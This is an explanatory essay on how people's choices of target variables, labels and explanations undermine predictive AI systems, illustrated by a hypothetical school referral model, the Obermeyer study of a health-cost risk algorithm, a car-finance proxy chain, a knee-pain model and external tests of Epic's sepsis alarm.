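# How human choices in framing problems, labelling data and producing explanations make AI systems untrustworthy

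## Where people's decisions enter an AI system

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Banks use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will soon get worse, and welfare offices to select applications for closer review. The same family of methods, applied to vast amounts of text, produces chatbots. People commonly call all of this artificial intelligence, or AI.

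The program finds patterns automatically, but people choose what it should predict, which past examples it learns from, what counts as the right answer for each example, and how to present the results to whoever has to act on them. A mistake in any of these decisions can make the system unreliable or unfair, even when the algorithm works as designed.

### From a goal to a decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but no program can work on that goal until someone turns it into a question with a measurable answer, a step researchers call problem formulation. A common solution, used as an example in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), is to treat "creditworthiness" as the probability that a borrower misses a payment. The missed payment is then the target variable, the thing the model predicts. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality the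 bank cares about but cannot observe. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives a similar example from hiring, in which an employer wants personable sales staff, cannot measure "personable", and settles for predicted sales figures.

Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, follows an imaginary loan model through the remaining stages, starting with the data. The bank's team has to decide whose records to gather, for example those of everyone in the state or only those of people who have applied for a loan before. It also chooses which facts will go into the model, such as income, occupation and debts. Each past borrower needs a label, which is the value of the target variable for that person, in this case whether they missed a payment. Sometimes the label is already in a database. In other projects a person, called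 a labeller, has to assign it by judgement, as when a recruiter rates old résumés.

The imaginary team trains its model on 600 of 1,000 past borrowers. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those borrowers' labels as closely as possible. The team uses another 100 borrowers to choose between versions of the model. It then tests the finished model on the last 300, whose data played no part in its training, and counts how often the predictions match the labels. After that, the team decides which cutoff on a score from 0 to 1 separates "lend" from "refuse", what reasons the loan officer and the applicant will get, and who acts on the result.

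People make choices at all these stages, but at three points they decide what the system's outputs mean. They choose the question the model answers when they frame the problem, and the correct answer for each example when they label the data. The explanations they produce then shape what the person receiving an output believes about the reasons for it. A better learning algorithm cannot by itself correct mistakes made at these points, because it uses the question and labels it is given, and training ends before anyone explains the outputs.

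Some models are readable by design, such as a points system that adds two points for a missed payment and subtracts one for a steady job. Wortman Vaughan calls these "glassbox" models in *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*. With a post-hoc explanation, a separate method accounts for a model's output afterwards, often by fitting a simpler model. How closely the simpler model matches the original is called fidelity. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes, but the rules of a points system cannot be, because those rules are the model.

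Predictive models can be trained on recorded outcomes, such as whether a loan went bad. A chatbot's reply to an open question has no such outcome, so the label is usually a person's judgment of the reply, for instance that it is better than another one. Developers also use language models to make these judgments, a practice whose validity *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions.

### A model that passes its test and fails its purpose

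Nevada uses a machine-learned prediction of which pupils will graduate on time to direct extra school funding, as *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes. Now suppose a hypothetical school wants to predict which pupils need help. It has no record of who needed help, but it does have a list of pupils whom teachers referred to learning support, so the data team makes referral the target variable.

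The team sets aside the records of 300 pupils to test the model. Suppose 60 of these pupils actually need help. Thirty of them disrupt lessons and skip homework, and the other 30 struggle quietly. Busy teachers referred 27 of the disruptive pupils, 3 of the quiet ones and nobody else. The model learns the link between disruption and referral, and flags all 30 disruptive pupils.

Measured against the referral list, the model does very well, with 98% accuracy. It disagrees with the list about only 6 of the 300 pupils. It flagged three loud pupils whom no teacher had referred, and did not flag three quiet pupils whom a teacher had referred. But the school's purpose is to find pupils who need help, and by that measure three of the six "errors" were correct. The model found 30 of the 60 pupils who need help, and none of the quiet ones.

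The school can calculate the 98% but not the 50%, because the referral list is its only record of need. Passi and Barocas argue more generally that if the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, nobody can tell from the test where the model goes wrong.

Adding more data of the same kind does not fix a problem in the labels. Suresh illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men because the records contain too few women, and it improves when she adds more. Her co-worker's hiring model, built from human ratings of résumés, gives women lower scores. He also adds more women, but nothing changes because the problem is in the ratings.

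In the thesis's notation, Y is what people care about (need), Y′ is what they record (referral), and *t* is the step that turns Y into Y′. The school wants a model that predicts Y from pupils' real circumstances, X, but it gets one that predicts Y′ from recorded facts, X′. Collecting data on more pupils changes only *s*, the step that draws a sample from the population. It doesn't change *t*, the step where the quiet pupils were lost from the data. The test labels also came through *t*, so the test measures how well the model predicts Y′, not how well it predicts Y.

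### Construct validity

The school's model lacks construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as need, intelligence or socioeconomic status. Construct validity comes from psychological testing, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued for applying it to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many of the harms described in research on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way someone chose to measure it.

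One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is software that many American school districts use to rate teachers. It uses changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness. The model assumes, among other things, that a pupil's score depends only on the effects of present and past teachers, so it does not account for a bad year at home. Even a simple quantity like income can be measured badly. Universal Credit, the British benefits system, added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach cite. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

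To check a measure, Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into seven parts, which Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, restates in plain terms. Face validity means that the measurements look plausible, and the school's list of disruptive pupils would probably pass. Content validity is harder to meet, since it requires that people agree on what the construct is and that the measure covers all of it. Referral misses pupils who struggle silently, and the staff may not even agree on whether "help" means tutoring or counselling. Convergent validity means that the measure lines up with others already known to be sound, such as a good reading test. Discriminant validity means that it tracks related things only as much as it should, and the school's model fails this test badly because it is close to a detector of disruption. Predictive validity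 concerns whether the measure predicts what it should, such as failed exams, and hypothesis validity concerns whether it supports worthwhile hypotheses about the construct. Consequential validity covers what happens once people act on the measure, such as quiet pupils falling further behind if support goes only to those flagged.

Most of these checks need a second source of information, and none needs a better algorithm. The school would have learned more from giving fifty unflagged pupils a reading test than from any refinement of the 98%. Some researchers are trying to make the checks routine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a finished model predicts its target with less error than it predicts something it is not meant to track. According to the paper, a model that fails has a problem in its formulation, regardless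 of its fairness scores.

The same paper shows why the word "label" causes confusion. It treats "proxy outcomes" and "label bias" as one topic, and some other papers likewise use "label choice" to mean the choice of target variable. Labelling, in the sense used for the recruiter above, means assigning values to examples one at a time. The school's labels were accurate records of referral, but the school was mistaken to choose referral as the target. Suppose it had instead asked teachers to tick every pupil who needs help, and they had ticked the same 27 loud pupils and 3 quiet ones. The framing would then have been sound and the labelling at fault. The numbers would be identical, but the school would need better instructions or different labellers rather than a new target.

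### Why a project team might not notice

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they arrived at their target variables. The interviewees started from whatever data existed and adjusted the question until it worked. The paper's title calls this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. They considered validity, but weighed it against accuracy, simplicity, cost and how easily the model would transfer to another site.

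The interviewees were stricter about accuracy than about validity. Several had hard cut-offs for accuracy. One decided whether a project should go ahead using a threshold of 0.7 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Validity has no single measure like this, and the interviewees were more willing to compromise on it, especially when the stakes seemed low. One had planned to predict complications of diabetes using a heart-related outcome, but switched to kidney function because the first outcome was hard to predict and the second was closer to the available data. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee said the standard would be stricter for real patients.

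Another interviewee caught a flaw much like the school's. A model for spotting coeliac disease was meant to screen everyone who came into the clinic, but only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The model predicted those results with good accuracy, so the accuracy figure didn't reveal the problem. The team found no workaround and dropped the project. The fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study can't show how often such flaws are caught, but the coeliac case suggests that catching them depends a lot on someone asking where the labels came from.

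Passi and Barocas reached a compatible conclusion by a different method, six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team working on car loans. Staff kept renegotiating what the problem was during the project, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The head of the imaginary school might well trust the model on hearing "98%", but that wouldn't make the model trustworthy. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trust as a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that justify relying on it. People can rely on bad systems and ignore good ones whose workings seem opaque. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that both trust and trustworthiness also depend on the task. The school's model is trustworthy for predicting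 what teachers will do, but not for finding pupils who need help, which is what the school wanted it for.

Researchers disagree about which properties justify trust in an AI system. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found a tension between those who look for transparency and those who look for demonstrated reliability, even if the system's workings can't be inspected. The school's case is a problem for both views. The model's reliability figure was excellent but irrelevant. Transparency would have helped only if it had extended to the target variable, because an honest explanation that the model flagged a pupil for disrupting lessons could easily have seemed sensible to the head.

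### Other places where systems go wrong

Two MIT theses place these decisions within the whole development of an AI system. Suresh's thesis lists seven sources of harm, from the state of the world before data collection to how people use the finished product. Balagopalan (2025), in *Operationalizing Reliable Machine Learning*, divides the work of making systems reliable into responsible data collection, robust algorithm development and fair model presentation. Neither uses framing, labelling and explanation as its categories. Suresh groups poor proxies and poor labelling together as "measurement bias". Balagopalan has no separate category for framing, but the work on how to collect human judgements falls under labelling and the work on presentation falls under explanation.

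Both also discuss at length failures that begin elsewhere. A sample may contain too few people from some group, as the heart-attack records did with women. A single model may serve groups for which the same fact means different things. The algorithm can also be at fault. Suresh cites research in which training a model to protect the privacy of the people in its data made it less accurate for under-represented groups. People can also misuse a system, as in Kentucky, where courts used risk scores in sentencing although developers had built the scores to guide the rehabilitation of prisoners.

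The textbook chapter *ML Operations* describes how a model's performance can decline without any error message as the data and users' behaviour drift from what they were during training. A model that works in one setting may also fail in another. Fairlearn's example is a tool for screening nursing applicants that somebody reuses for jobs in information technology.

A useful test for each case is whether the failure would persist with a better algorithm, a larger sample, stable conditions and proper use. People also chose the algorithm and decided to reuse the nursing tool, but counting those choices would make every failure a human one. The school's failure would persist, the heart-attack model's would not, and Kentucky's might not have. Many real cases will give a mixed answer because, according to Fairlearn, the causes of unfair behaviour are hard to tell apart and often make one another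 worse.

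## Health costs used as a measure of health need

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated long-term illnesses dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients with the greatest need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race. The disparity arose because it was designed to predict how much each patient would cost, which it did well, rather than how much care each patient needed.

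### From need to cost

The algorithm scores patients using the previous year's insurance claims, which include their age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their own doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

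Ideally a hospital would pick the patients whom the programme would help most, but it is difficult to estimate how each person would fare with and without it. Health systems assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is hard to measure too, so the developer chose a proxy for it, total medical spending in the coming year, as the target variable.

Using cost to measure health need was an ordinary choice. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer described cost as an efficient summary of medical needs that is already in many datasets and needs no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

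### Unbiased on cost, biased on illness

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues had access to one algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, along with the medical records of the people it had scored. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

They compared Black and White patients who had the same score, and looked at what happened to them in the year the score was meant to predict. If the two groups have the same average outcome at every score, the score is calibrated across race. In symbols, the test is whether

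E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where R is the risk score, W and B are the two groups, and E is the average of the outcome Y. The answer depends on what Y is.

A bias check against cost, the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

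The algorithm failed this test when Y was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The difference in HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points, which other research links to a 30% difference in death rates.

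Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending for the same amount of illness. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less a year on average, or $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were also the same. Across the whole sample, their average cost was higher, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker, but the difference was smaller than their illness would suggest. Less was spent on specialists and inpatient surgery for them, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

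Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, and on relations between patients and doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the preventive care that doctors recommended when the doctor was also Black. The hospital's data do not show how much each cause contributes, but whatever keeps a patient from getting care, an accurate prediction of their spending will understate their need.

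### Two patients with the same illnesses

This can happen even when the predictions contain no errors. As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 a year to a patient's medical bills, and easy access to doctors adds another $1,800 through check-ups and specialist visits.

Ann and Beth both have four chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and can take time off work, so her care costs 4 × $1,800 + $1,800 = $9,000. Beth works shifts and lives an hour from the nearest specialist, so her care costs 4 × $1,800 = $7,200. Carol has only three conditions but the same easy access as Ann, so her care also costs 3 × $1,800 + $1,800 = $7,200.

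A perfect cost model predicts these three figures. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of $9,000 or more, Ann gets a place and Beth does not. Beth would need a fifth condition to qualify. The model also gives Beth the same rank as Carol, who is healthier. Comparing predicted with actual costs reveals no errors for any of them.

Removing race from the inputs would not fix this, because Beth's claims history would still show her lower spending. As with the school's model, more data or a better algorithm would not help either. A model trained to predict the number of conditions would rank Ann and Beth equally, with Carol below them.

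### What changed with the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the disparity by simulating a programme without it. They replaced the least sick White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

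The figure people often remember comes from a simulation, not from a better model. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which nobody knows when the score is produced. For a more realistic test, the study trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, but with different targets. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The results below are for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, among those not used in training.

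| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find, but the differences in performance were modest. The group's racial make-up varied far more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from the first row to the last. A team that compared only accuracy could easily have thought the three targets were interchangeable.

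The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It comes from diagnoses in medical records, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. If that is more common among Black patients, the study understates the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Even narrower medical targets, such as sepsis, have competing definitions.

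After their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Together, the researchers and the developer kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. When the paper came out, the new target was still experimental, and the researchers were working unpaid with the developer on a better version that they hoped to include in a future release.

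A more recent audit of the case suggests that predictions needed checking for differences by sex as well as race. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) trained two fairly simple models, one on cost and the other on the number of conditions, and compared their predictions with patients' actual conditions. Training on conditions again reduced the gap between Black and White patients, by 0.47 of a condition. The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 of a condition, as would be expected if women spend more than equally ill men. The model trained on conditions had no such gap, and the commercial score had only a small one, of 0.11. The result is therefore mainly a warning about using cost as a target, not evidence of a second serious fault in the product.

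### The case for predicting cost

The study did not name the product, but New York officials soon identified it as Impact Pro, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On October 25, 2019, the heads of the state's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful in the state, "whether intentional or not".

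UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but New York had objected to using cost to decide who needed care. The company also said that the score was one of many pieces of information, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

The hospital's records offer a partial test of that second argument. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked the same number of patients at random from each band of risk scores, a difference small enough to be chance. It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions. There is little sign that doctors' judgement made up for the algorithm's bias, although enrolment also depended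 on administrative factors that the researchers could not see.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst interviewed by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She pointed out that the study covered a single academic medical centre, and that good practice is to combine several sources of information. In her view, hospitals that gave up such tools altogether would lose their benefits along with their faults. The developer repeated the analysis nationally and found the same mismatch between scores and illness in millions of other patients. This partly answers her concerns, but doesn't show how other hospitals acted on the scores.

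I find the most persuasive defence in the study itself.

The programme is partly meant to reduce spending, and the largest savings may come from the patients with the highest future costs. For a hospital with that aim, cost is close to the goal itself, not just a stand-in for it.

These programmes reduce costs mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The models should therefore be compared on avoidable cost, and on that measure the hospital would have lost very little by switching from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than both, at 21.5%, and also selected more Black patients than the total-cost model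 did. None of the three models predicts whom the programme would help, so using any of them to select patients assumes that those with greater need benefit more.

### How a car-finance team chose its target

The study of the health algorithm examined a finished product, so it cannot show how the developer chose cost as a measure of need. Passi and Barocas could watch such a decision being made because one of them worked as a data scientist at the company they studied, which they call DataVector. The project belonged to a subsidiary, "CarCorp", that collects the details of people with poor or limited credit histories who want to finance a car. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

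CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the financing.

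The team needed records of dealers' past decisions for that. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and dealers had little reason to do so. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information and urged the business team to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

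They turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and perhaps a model could predict the ranges for the rest. But the ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500.

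The business analysts then suggested predicting only whether a person's score was above or below 500, rather than which range it fell in. According to market research and industry wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. This made the data easier to use, but many people were still in the 476–525 range and could be on either side of the line. The best models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without paying for it first. The company halted the project two months later.

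By then, a credit score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each step was a sensible response to a practical obstacle, and the team kept describing its goal as better leads. A business analyst later attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, which had little to do with what dealers wanted.

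The change of target would have affected which borrowers reached a dealer. The matching plan gave most people some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them, whereas anyone the model put below 500 under the credit-score plan might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to similar people before. But matching would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while a credit-score rule might have sent them customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either plan is clearly fairer. They point out that the team never discussed the question and instead chose on the basis of data, cost and convenience.

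This was one project at one company, although the researchers saw similar patterns in other projects there. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists in education and health care, who described comparable habits. One is "piggybacking", or adopting a target that others have already used for a similar problem. For example, an interviewee working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so. Piggybacking may help explain how cost prediction became standard across an industry. A team that copies an accepted target can easily justify its choice, but it also copies any flaw in the original.

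### Tools for comparing targets

Most software for checking the fairness of a model takes the target as given. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive simulator that lets people change it. The user imagines building a hiring algorithm and defines a "good" employee in two different ways, each time by setting sliders for memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The simulator applies each definition to real people's cognitive test results, labels some of the high scorers as good employees, and trains a separate model on each set of labels. It then shows how the two models differ in whom they select, by gender, age, education and nationality.

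Gala and colleagues report that different definitions of the target often produce major differences in who gets selected. The simulator is therefore a good demonstration for managers who have never thought of the target as a choice. However, the researchers invented its definitions because they had no access to real employers' targets, and they leave it to future studies to test whether using the tool changes how anyone builds or buys an algorithm.

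*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents a numerical check called AEquity. It estimates how many examples a model would need to learn the patterns in each group's data for a given outcome, then compares the estimates. A large difference is a sign that the same label may describe different kinds of patients. In a test on the health-cost case with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the estimates for Black and White patients at high risk of large total costs differed by a factor of about 1.4. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant.

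The AEquity check therefore identified the better target from a small sample, before anyone had trained a full model. This was easier than it would be in a real project, because earlier research had already found the problem and supplied the alternative. AEquity can compare candidate targets, but a project team would first have to think of including chronic conditions among them.

### Training on patients' pain

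A different target can also reveal something that the usual measure misses. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses an example from a 2021 study by Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues on knee osteoarthritis, an often painful joint disease. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients, even when radiologists judge their X-rays to be equally bad. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the radiologists' grading system may overlook some physical causes. Doctors developed the standard system, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, decades ago in White British populations.

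Pierson's team trained a neural network, a type of model well suited to images, to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. An obvious alternative was to train it to reproduce the radiologists' grades, but it would then miss whatever the grades leave out. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and other features of the X-ray, but pain was the main target. The team developed it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295.

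In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so its score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30%, against 8%).

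Because the network was given only X-rays, these results suggest that a good part of the unexplained pain has a visible cause in the knee. Pierson's team also checked whether the network had simply learned to recognise a patient's race from the image and predict more pain for Black patients. They found that it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did even within racial groups. The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the target. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included them.

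The choice of measure could affect treatment, because patients with worse X-ray grades are more likely to get knee replacements. Under a simple rule that required both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify for surgery based on the radiologists' grade, and 22% based on the network's score.

The network accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, and the grade for only 10%. Grote and Keeling note that the study does not explain what causes the pain, and that nobody can say which features of the knee the network relies on. They also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that the network is less accurate for White patients. Pierson's team had no data on how surgeons make their decisions, and could not test whether patients would do better if surgeons used the new score.

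## A sepsis alarm and the definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths. Treatment works best when it starts early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in deaths.

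But the early symptoms are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says it is hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. An alarm that went off before staff suspected anything could therefore save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have installed a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, which also supplies their medical records software.

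The alarm is designed to detect the illness itself, unlike the cost model, but its developers still had to decide which patients counted as having sepsis, and from what moment. Both decisions strongly affect how well the alarm appears to work.

### Three ways to count a case

No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers and officials use rules that a computer can apply to hospital records. Dutta and colleagues compared three of these rules.

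Sepsis-3, which an international group of experts published in 2016, is the most common definition of sepsis in research. It requires a suspected infection and a marked decline in organ function. In practice, "suspected infection" means that staff ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals' care. SEP-1 requires at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, together with failing organs. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for tracking national rates, requires failing organs and a sustained course of antibiotics.

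The rules also date the onset of sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues dated it from the signs of inflammation and organ failure under SEP-1, but from the first culture or antibiotic under Sepsis-3, so the onset recorded under Sepsis-3 depended partly on when a doctor acted.

### What Epic counted as sepsis

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a fixed formula that turns facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

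Epic developed the formula using 405,000 patient encounters. The company counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, criticised both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes don't reliably show who had sepsis. A model built this way also learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Clinicians miss some cases, and the data would probably record those patients as not having sepsis.

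### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh and other Michigan researchers tested the alarm on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their university's hospitals. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the CDC's criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

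The model's area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing would achieve 0.5. At 0.63, the model ranks about 37 of every 100 such pairs the wrong way round.

With the alert threshold at six, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were right. All but 183 of those 843 patients had received timely antibiotics anyway, so only about one alert in 38 was for a sepsis patient who had not.

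Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals do before using the model and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. It would not have changed the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

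Epic's other argument, that the 183 patients were people staff might otherwise have missed, was stronger. In *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company told TechTarget that the model could identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did. But an alert would have helped those 183 patients only if busy staff had acted on an alarm that was wrong about seven times out of eight.

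Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. He said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), a study at a South Carolina hospital, fits that view. It identified cases by diagnosis codes and found an area under the curve of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But the patients were also different, which may have affected the result. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

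### When a prediction counts

Even after researchers agree on who had sepsis, they have to decide which of a patient's many scores to test. Suppose the alert threshold is 6, and a man comes into hospital at 8 a.m. with a chest infection. At 10 a.m. his score is 3. At 11 a.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so by noon his score has risen to 9 and the alarm goes off. At 1 p.m. laboratory results show that his kidneys are failing, and he now meets the definition of sepsis. By evening his score is 30. A woman in the next bed, who does not have sepsis and is not treated for it, never scores above 5.

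A common way to test such a model is to compare patients' highest scores. Over the whole stay, the man's 30 is higher than the woman's 5, so the model ranks them correctly. The ranking is still correct if the test counts only his scores from before 1 p.m., when his highest was 9, and the alarm appears to have given an hour's warning. But before the doctor acted, his highest score was 3, so the model ranked him below the woman and the doctor learned nothing from the alarm.

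Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this comparison on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Lactate can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

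| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
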